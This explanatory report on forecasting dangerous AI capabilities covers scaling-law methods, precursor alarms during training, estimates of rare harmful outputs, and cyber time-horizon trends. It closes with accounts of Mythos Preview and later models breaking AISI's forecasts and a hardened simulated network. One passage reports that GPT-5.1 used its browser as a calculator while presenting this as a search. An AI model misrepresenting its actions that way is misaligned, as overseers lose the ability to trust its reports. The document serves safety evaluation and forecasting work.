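Plotted as log(−log p) against log N, the formula is a straight line that forecasters can extend. It has the same form if compute replaces N, as long as the training data grows in proportion to the model.

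In a hypothetical example, two models attempt a hacking task, the second trained with ten times as much compute as the first. Their true success rates are 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. With 100 attempts each, the first has a 99 per cent chance of never succeeding and the second a 90 per cent chance, so a tester would probably see no successes from either. With 100,000 attempts each, the tester would expect about 10 successes from the first and about 100 from the second, enough to see the improvement.

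The formula predicts a slower rise than if the success rate kept growing tenfold, which would give 1 per cent, then 10 per cent, then certain success. As the success rate p rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, −log p (with natural logarithms) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so ten times the compute multiplies −log p by 0.75. If this continues, the success rate reaches 0.56 per cent after the next tenfold increase in compute and 5.4 per cent after two more such increases.

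The line may also bend, so the next table compares it with two curves that pass through the same two measurements. In one, the multiplier rises to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 with successive tenfold increases, so progress slows. In the other, it falls to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, so progress speeds up.

| Compute relative to the first model | Progress slows | Straight line | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
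| 100 times | 0.40% | 0.56% | 0.79% |
| 1,000 times | 0.91% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 times | 1.5% | 5.4% | 15% |

The forecasts in the last row range from 1.5 to 15 per cent, and all three fit the two measurements equally well. A third model, with 100 times the compute of the first, would probably show which curve is right, since 100,000 attempts would produce about 400, 560 or 790 successes, depending on the curve. Chance also affects the forecasts. If the first model had happened to succeed 7 or 13 times instead of 10, the straight-line forecast in the last row would be 7.4 or 4.2 per cent.

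Even the second model could be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly against the same target. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required working out an unusual rule from four examples. On five of them, progress sped up as models grew, bending the curve of performance against model size. The researchers could fit curves to these results afterwards but did not claim to predict them. One possible explanation is that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and a better one takes over as the model grows.

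They also proved that if success at each step of a multi-step task follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows instead, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then holds the model back. A straight-line forecast for a long attack could therefore predict the danger too early if the hardest step limits progress, or too late if a new mechanism appears.

The forecasts that Hu and colleagues checked were mostly good. In their best result, they used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987 per cent of HumanEval attempts, and it solved 5.990 per cent. With a different mixture of training data, the HumanEval forecast was 3 per cent too high, and on a task of guessing films from emoji it was 19 per cent too high. The forecasts also did not extrapolate far. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as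 the largest model used for fitting, which meant roughly 2.6 times the compute.

### Making the task easier for small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a method that needs less computing power. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. A forecaster can fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, record how capable a model must be for the ability to appear in each case, and extrapolate to predict when it will appear without fine-tuning.

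They described the score with a line that is flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises. The value depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to estimate (C is not compute here). To forecast the ordinary model, they set D to the handful of examples that a user would normally include in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method worked on all four benchmarks they tried, but it could not forecast far ahead. On MMLU, a broad exam, it could predict the start of an ability that needed 4.3 times as much compute as the models used for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about 2 times on a grammar test and on CommonsenseQA.

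They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous standard. In a separate experiment with Meta's Llama 2 models, they forecast when larger versions would start to solve hard programming problems. They put the starting point at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and estimated that Meta would need about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) to reach it. An error of 0.1 in the loss could thus correspond to a large error in model size. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained such a model on the same data.

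A newer method gives the small models hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models part of a worked solution to each problem, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored almost nothing without help. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit both with one S-shaped curve. In its simplest form it is

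S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)))

where H is the amount of help and the three β values are constants. Small models with hints supply enough information to estimate the constants. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model working alone.

The best demonstration used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

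The improvement is large, but the comparison overstates it. When small models score near zero, a forecast from an ordinary curve is almost a guess. In one case, it predicted a score of nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12. The larger models also already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after seeing how models of every size responded to hints. Chance also affected the results. In the tests where a stronger model influenced the answers, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used one training run at each size instead of three. A developer that can afford only one run per size should expect less accurate forecasts.

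The further ahead a method can predict, the more warning it can give. If a developer's largest runs used five times as much compute each year, a forecast for a model trained with 4 times today's compute would give about ten months' notice. A forecast for 1,000 times today's compute would give more than four years' notice, but it would assume that training methods stay the same.

### Inferring shared skills from many public models

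Outsiders usually cannot train a series of models, but they can test the ones that developers have published. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying skills, which they interpreted as general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores between models. General ability alone accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

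Within a model family, the skills rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much skill they got from the same compute, so a single curve based on compute predicts poorly across families. Ruan and colleagues instead used an S-shaped curve to predict performance on harder tasks from the skills. This lets forecasters combine data from many developers' models, which makes it easier to see how performance changes across apparent jumps. Performance on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction, followed a steep but smooth curve.

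The researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and that September checked them against 20 models released since, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well. This later test is better evidence than most of the other studies offer, because the researchers could not adjust the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

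Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models. Programming skill was one of the best predictors. In another test, they predicted how much larger models would gain from step-by-step prompting. So forecasters may be able to anticipate the growing benefit of an elicitation technique they already know about.

The method gives limited early warning because it predicts a model's score on a harder task from its other abilities, which the forecaster must know or estimate first. If the next model belongs to a known family, the forecaster can estimate them from planned compute. For a new design or training recipe, the forecaster may have to wait until the developer has trained the model and run the ordinary benchmarks. To fit a curve, the forecaster also needs some existing models that do at least slightly better than chance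 at the target task.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of skill in models that cannot yet solve a task. They gave each model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted the next word, for example how often the expert's word was among its top five guesses. A model that cannot produce a solution may still predict its important steps from the preceding text. A combination of such measures predicted how 18 models ranked on difficult reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text.

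The measures also helped to choose training data. Patel and colleagues used very small models to predict, for pairs drawn from 25 collections of text, which collection would produce the better model at a billion parameters. The predictions were correct for more than 85 per cent of the pairs and took about one hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. A developer might use a similar test to find out whether a planned set of training data would make a model better at hacking, although the test would predict only how the models rank, not their scores.

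In another experiment, the measures predicted a single model's scores later in its training run with about half the average error of forecasts from loss or compute. Loss or compute was still more accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues found no single measure that worked best everywhere, and they did not test agent tasks.

### What training after pretraining changes

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful work. This makes forecasts based on pretraining compute less reliable, because two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different abilities. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a model that solves a task only once in a thousand attempts may still improve quickly without becoming any larger. Researchers have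 also used partial solutions as hints to train models on problems the models never solve alone.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured the combined effect of post-training methods. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that 98 per cent of post-trained models do not exceed, using about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. This score is an estimate of what a developer could achieve with good post-training.

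Researchers tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and comparing it with models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models with the same pretraining compute kept exceeding the old boundary. These results fit the finding that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on a broad knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

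Hacking probably resembles mathematics more than a knowledge test in this respect, because it depends on reasoning and a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. If so, forecasts from pretraining compute would tend to underestimate hacking ability. The evidence is indirect, since Zhang and colleagues did not separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of post-training. They also compared only models within the same range of compute, so their results do not show how well the boundary extends to larger models. Including compute reduced the average error in the share of models below the boundary only moderately, from 3.6 percentage points to 2.2.

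The other methods can account for post-training if forecasters apply them to finished models. Ruan and colleagues did so for their agent forecasts, and van Adrichem and colleagues for several post-trained model families. But such forecasts assume that the next model will be post-trained in much the same way as earlier ones. If a developer greatly expands reinforcement learning or finds a better way to do it, the old curve may no longer apply. Krajewski and colleagues warn of this for their own formula, which they fitted only to pretrained models before any post-training.

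### From benchmarks to dangerous abilities

None of the experiments above forecast a dangerous capability directly. The closest were Snell and colleagues' forecast for hard programming problems and Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for agent tasks. Both involve skills a hacker needs, but neither involves a defended network or a long series of dependent steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they did not try hints on safety tests, and they recommend trying this in future work.

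Cost is one obstacle. A single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million to $500 million. Small models are much cheaper to run, and testers could sample only the hardest steps of the attack, but someone must first identify those steps.

Hints may be more practical for long attacks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task. In AISI's 32-step attack, for example, testers could start a weak model after step 30, then after step 25, and so on back to the beginning. They could measure how the success rate changes with the number of remaining steps, then use that pattern to predict how stronger models would do without hints. This would need a record of at least one successful attack, which a human expert could supply before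 any model could.

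## Warning signs during training and in small samples of use

Once training has begun, a developer can examine the model's own checkpoints, including their internal workings, and before release it can test the finished model on a sample of queries. Forecasts from this evidence leave less time to act than forecasts made before training, but they are based on the model the developer will release rather than on other models.

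### Mechanisms that form before an ability

Some abilities depend on a precursor, an internal mechanism that forms first. The best-understood example supports copying a pattern from earlier in the text. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds that work as a pair. A previous-token head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and an induction head uses those records to predict the next token.

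In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head marks "sat" as a word that came after "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds the word with that mark, "sat", and makes it more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of words, even random ones, but only if the marks exist. A developer who sees previous-token heads forming therefore has some reason to expect the copying ability soon.

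Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, in every model they studied with more than one layer. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the heads reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that the heads cause it is mainly correlational.

Part of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads appear is about

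U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages the model processes at each step and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, U is about 2,800 steps. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters very closely, and model size made no significant difference. But it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, and such runs still differ.

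### Forecasting a single training run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tries to predict those differences. Its author, Gunner Levi Howe, trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with many repeated passages, changing only the random seed. An alarm went off when a head in the first layer attended strongly enough to the previous token. Howe counted the ability as present once the model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 units of loss, or roughly seven times the probability for the right token.

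The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It appeared earlier in runs with earlier alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match in order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a range around each forecast, 300 steps wide, which contained the true arrival in all 15 of the other runs. Without an alarm, a forecaster who knew the usual spread could have given a 1,750-step range for every run, so the alarm made the forecast about six times as precise.

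A useful signal has to combine a long lead with few false alarms. Rank correlation alone would have been misleading, because an alarm based on training loss matched the order of arrivals equally well but had a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived. Judging alarms only by lead time would also be misleading, since an alarm that goes off at the first step has the longest possible lead.

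Howe tested for false alarms on 15 training runs in which the ability could not form. Ten models trained on text without repeated passages, so training did not reward copying, and five had only one layer, too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. This is encouraging, but 15 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 18 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

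Howe also fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new kinds of training runs. The forecast range included the point when the capability appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

### A misleading language and a shifting lead

In these languages, a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe then built a language in which the next word also depended on the word before the current one, so that previous-token heads would be useful for something besides copying. The alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying could not develop.

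The problem was fixed by an alarm that went off only if the previous-token signal and a slight early improvement at copying were both present at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs where the ability formed, it correctly predicted the order in which the runs would gain it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was good enough alone. The early improvement gave false alarms in two runs, and in the original language it had given no information about when the ability would form.

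Dangerous abilities are likely to present the same difficulty. A mechanism that helps a model find flaws in software probably also helps it fix them, so an alarm based on that mechanism alone could go off for models that will never be able to carry out an attack.

The lead time also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, more than doubled the interval between alarm and arrival, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. But across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to arrival. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a multiplier of about 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36, and all five runs of another blind test fell within that range. The new rule is more general but less precise, since an alarm at step 5,000 gives a range of 5,550 to 6,800, four times as wide as the original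 300 steps.

These tests are careful, but they address a very small problem. Howe worked alone, with tiny models and a single graphics card, and studied one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. Larger public models show the same order of events. After 1 billion tokens of training, a checkpoint of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute AllenAI, had the precursor but could not copy. The next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, could copy. Such checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs because developers usually publish only one run for each set of settings.

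### Abilities without a known precursor

Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, so some researchers look for signals that do not require one. One test case is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* that a change in the pattern of recent weight updates preceded every observed case of grokking, in models with 150,000 to 124 million parameters.

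A signal that precedes every event may still be a poor warning if it also appears when no event follows. Howe found a general signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of grokking, but it failed a planned confirmation test. It also appeared in runs that never grokked, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure.

Developers could also watch simpler skills instead of internal mechanisms. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks, such as translating a word or putting it in capitals, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs. A developer could use this order to check whether a model is learning skills earlier than expected.

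The order is a rough guide, though. In 22 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its component tasks, the model learned the combined task before at least one component. A developer who waited for every component skill of an attack to appear before responding could therefore be too late. Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from the model's internal activity, with good accuracy. But they measured that activity on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method currently requires a model that can already do the task at least sometimes.

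Tests of a checkpoint's answers can also miss what the model has already learned. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a small public model. It rated "is" as a more likely next word than "are". The researchers then kept the model's internal activity unchanged but replaced the final step, which turns that activity into words, with the one from the end of training. The model now rated "are" as more likely, so its internal activity already contained the information needed for the right answer. The effect appeared very early in training and on simple two-choice tasks, so it may not matter for an ability as complex as hacking.

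### New abilities and rare outputs

Forecasting a finished model's behavior is different from forecasting new abilities during training, because the model's weights no longer change. It may still produce a harmful output so rarely that a test misses it, and the output may then appear as people use the model more. For example, a model with safeguards may be able to write attack software but refuse almost every time someone asks.

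If a model produces an output only rarely, a test with few attempts will usually miss it, just as such tests miss small models' rare successes at hard tasks. The output still becomes almost certain once enough people use the model. If the model cannot produce the output at all, more attempts make no difference. When the output never appears in a test, the result does not show whether it is rare or impossible.

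Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate success over many attempts from a small number. They estimate how the chance of success in one attempt varies across a set of problems, and make most of their attempts on the hardest problems because these determine how the success rate grows with more attempts. Their method assumes that the chance for each problem stays fixed, so it does not account for attackers who learn from failed attempts and would probably succeed sooner.

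### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask a slightly different question. If a developer has tested a thousand queries, how dangerous will the worst of a million be? For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful output, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

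A higher score means a more dangerous query. For the most dangerous queries, the relationship between the score and its rarity is often close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the worst should be about one in n, so forecasters set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

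ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

They then convert it back to a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

In a hypothetical test, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing attack instructions, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If this trend continues, it can be extended to forecast the risk at larger numbers of queries.

| Number of queries | Probability for the most dangerous query |
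|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful response, but could still forecast that the worst query in a million would produce one about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the settings they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1.7 per cent would count as accurate if the true probability were anywhere from 0.17 to 17 per cent.

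Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets a single response. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of five million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one is more than 99 per cent.

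### Queries missing from the test

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of this work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, since measurements near the surface would miss a cold spring at the bottom.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such failures with real user prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others and were wrong by a factor of about 60. Offensive language is a different problem from attacks, but the statistical weakness is the same. If a rare kind of prompt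 is much more dangerous than the rest and the test contains none, the highest scores in the test don't reflect that danger.

The forecast did better in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), where 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries gave a reliable estimate of the worst risk in the rest. The set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so the two groups were probably very similar. Real attackers, however, look for kinds of prompt that the developer has not tried, and Jones and colleagues did not test their method against people who adapt in this way.

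Testers can reach rarer failures by approaching them in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, five stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often leading models produce extremely long responses. The estimate depends on how the prompts were generated, and they warn against reading it as the frequency in real use.

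### What a developer could learn before deciding

A precursor alarm is most relevant to deciding whether to continue training. Suppose the pattern in Howe's small models also held for a dangerous ability that arrives on day 60 of a 90-day run. The alarm would go off on about day 51, with the ability forecast to arrive between day 56 and day 69. The developer would have a little over a week to test more often, strengthen its security or stop. It would know roughly when the ability would pass the level the alarm was designed for, but not how strong the ability would become.

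An alarm that warns of hacking ability during training would require knowledge that nobody has published. A developer would have to know which mechanism to watch, and would have to measure false alarms by testing the alarm on training runs in which the ability could not form. Such runs would be hard to design. Mythos Preview learned to hack through training in coding and reasoning, so removing security material from the training data might not block the ability, and removing all the code would produce a very different model. A developer with only one large run could not measure the false-alarm rate directly.

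Forecasts of rare outputs are more relevant to release because they show how a risk that looks negligible in testing could grow with the number of users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more direct method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these rates with those in real use.

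The predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Yet for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, and one forecast was 21 times too low. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

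Simulating old conversations with a new model can reveal problems that the developer did not name in advance. An automated search of the simulated conversations would have found a new habit in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But old conversations test only what their users asked for. If nobody asked the earlier model to break into a company's network because it plainly couldn't, the simulation would not show whether the new model can.

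## Extrapolating progress over time, and how such forecasts have done

Most people who need a forecast, including governments and hospitals, have data only on models that companies have already released. The simplest forecast extends the past trend in capabilities to estimate when they will reach a dangerous level. Forecasters don't need to know how the models work, and the trend already reflects every cause of past progress, from more computing power to better training methods. The method's weakness is that it assumes these causes will keep contributing at the same rate.

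### Time horizons and doubling times

A trend that runs for years needs a measure that still works as models improve. An ordinary test score can't rise above 100 per cent, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares models by the length of task they can complete. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks and have the model attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, so the researchers can fit an S-shaped curve:

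p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of h if b is 1. Horizons measure how long tasks take an expert, not how long the model works, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish one-hour tasks in minutes.

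AISI measures time horizons for hacking, using self-contained tasks that test skills such as attacking web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. With that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes.

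If horizons grow exponentially, the horizon after m months is

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. A rise from 4 to 16 minutes over 16 months is two doublings, so D is 8 months. With more than two models, forecasters plot the logarithm of the horizon against the date and find the straight line that best fits the points. AISI uses only the most capable models at any given time.

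The result depends on where the trend line starts. Suppose that horizons double every 12 months for a year and then every 4 months for another year. A line through both years gives a doubling time of 6 months, which is slower than the current pace. A line through the second year alone gives the current pace but rests on half as many models, so one unusual model could distort it. Forecasters can't avoid this trade-off, because they can detect a change of pace only after several models have shown it.

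### Indices that combine many tests

Another approach is to merge many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats each score as the result of a contest between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

The score is s, the model's ability is C, the benchmark's difficulty is d, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting C, d and a to all the known scores at once lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, through a third model that shares a test with each. It also lets the index continue after older tests become too easy.

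For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI built such an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and had to decide what counted as a perfect score on each. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to take over programs through 898 known flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws make this possible. Epoch therefore treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave similar results.

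The units of an index have no natural meaning, so a ten-point rise does not show how much more damage a model could do. Epoch expresses a model's lead as the number of months it is ahead of the trend. This is also more useful for planning a response, because it shows how much preparation time planners would have lost by relying on a forecast based on the trend.

### The trend that Mythos Preview broke

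The best test of these methods came in the spring of 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models (models that write out long reasoning before they answer). AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models substantially exceeded the two trends.

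The size of the miss is easiest to see by starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and extending each trend.

| Months after Sonnet 4.5 | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 24 | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in AISI's suite that AISI estimated would take an expert more than eight hours, and it did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. On the faster trend, the 80 per cent horizon would have reached eight hours about 23 months after Sonnet 4.5, in late summer 2027. On the slower trend, it would have done so around the end of 2028.

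This comparison probably exaggerates the jump. Sonnet 4.5 is a single model and may have been below the trend line, and six tasks is a very small sample. A model that reliably solves 80 per cent of all eight-hour hacking tasks and always fails the others would have a 26 per cent chance of solving all six in a random sample, so a perfect result does not prove that the true rate is much above 80 per cent. The longest task in the suite takes an estimated 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

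The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed few experts on the longest tasks. But even if experts needed only a quarter of the estimated time, the models would have been completing two-hour tasks when the faster trend implied 39-minute tasks. The token limit held the scores down. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out models one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to a horizon of 37 to 44 minutes after six months. That horizon range would have been far too narrow as a forecast for the next model, because the check shows only how well the past data agree.

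AISI did not offer either estimate as a forecast. It describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and the February figure was internal at the time. But AISI tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and they can't prepare without assuming something about the next model. Anyone who assumed that the trend would hold was badly wrong within two or three months. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, which fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months when Mythos Preview was added.

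### How large the jump was

On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a straight-line trend that began in early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A lead of 7 months is large for a trend little more than a year old, but much smaller than the lead AISI's long tasks seem to imply. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an extra 7 months of progress would raise the horizon from 39 minutes to just under two hours, and an extra 13 months would raise it to about four and a half hours.

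The two measures use different tasks and trend lines, so some disagreement is expected. AISI's longest tasks also probably happened to suit these models, which would make a lead of many months look like one of more than a year. Epoch's estimate draws on many more tests and is the better guide to the size of the jump, although much of the lead came from a few of them: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and an Anthropic test on smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency.

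Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests. Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, whose release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that they were partly right about the scores, because some published results came from an early, weaker checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, which was stronger and not available to the public.

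The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws in programs, one of the two skills that Anthropic had advertised. The other is writing exploits, the pieces of code or input that an attacker then uses to take advantage of those flaws. Epoch's index mostly measures exploit writing, where the improvement was clear. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

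The real-world evidence on finding flaws is ambiguous. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, so the increase may reflect spending as much as the models' skill. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

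Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. If finding flaws was already easy and writing exploits was the step that held attackers back, progress in writing exploits alone would turn many known flaws into usable attacks, which would explain how one improvement could have such a large effect. To foresee this, forecasters would have needed separate trends for finding flaws and writing exploits, and some idea of which was holding attackers back.

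### A harder network, seven months later

After April, AISI built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security than the earlier 32-step network and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

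*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's network, which had three separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on an ordinary attacker's computer, connected to the network but without a valid account. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, with no further guidance from AISI. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

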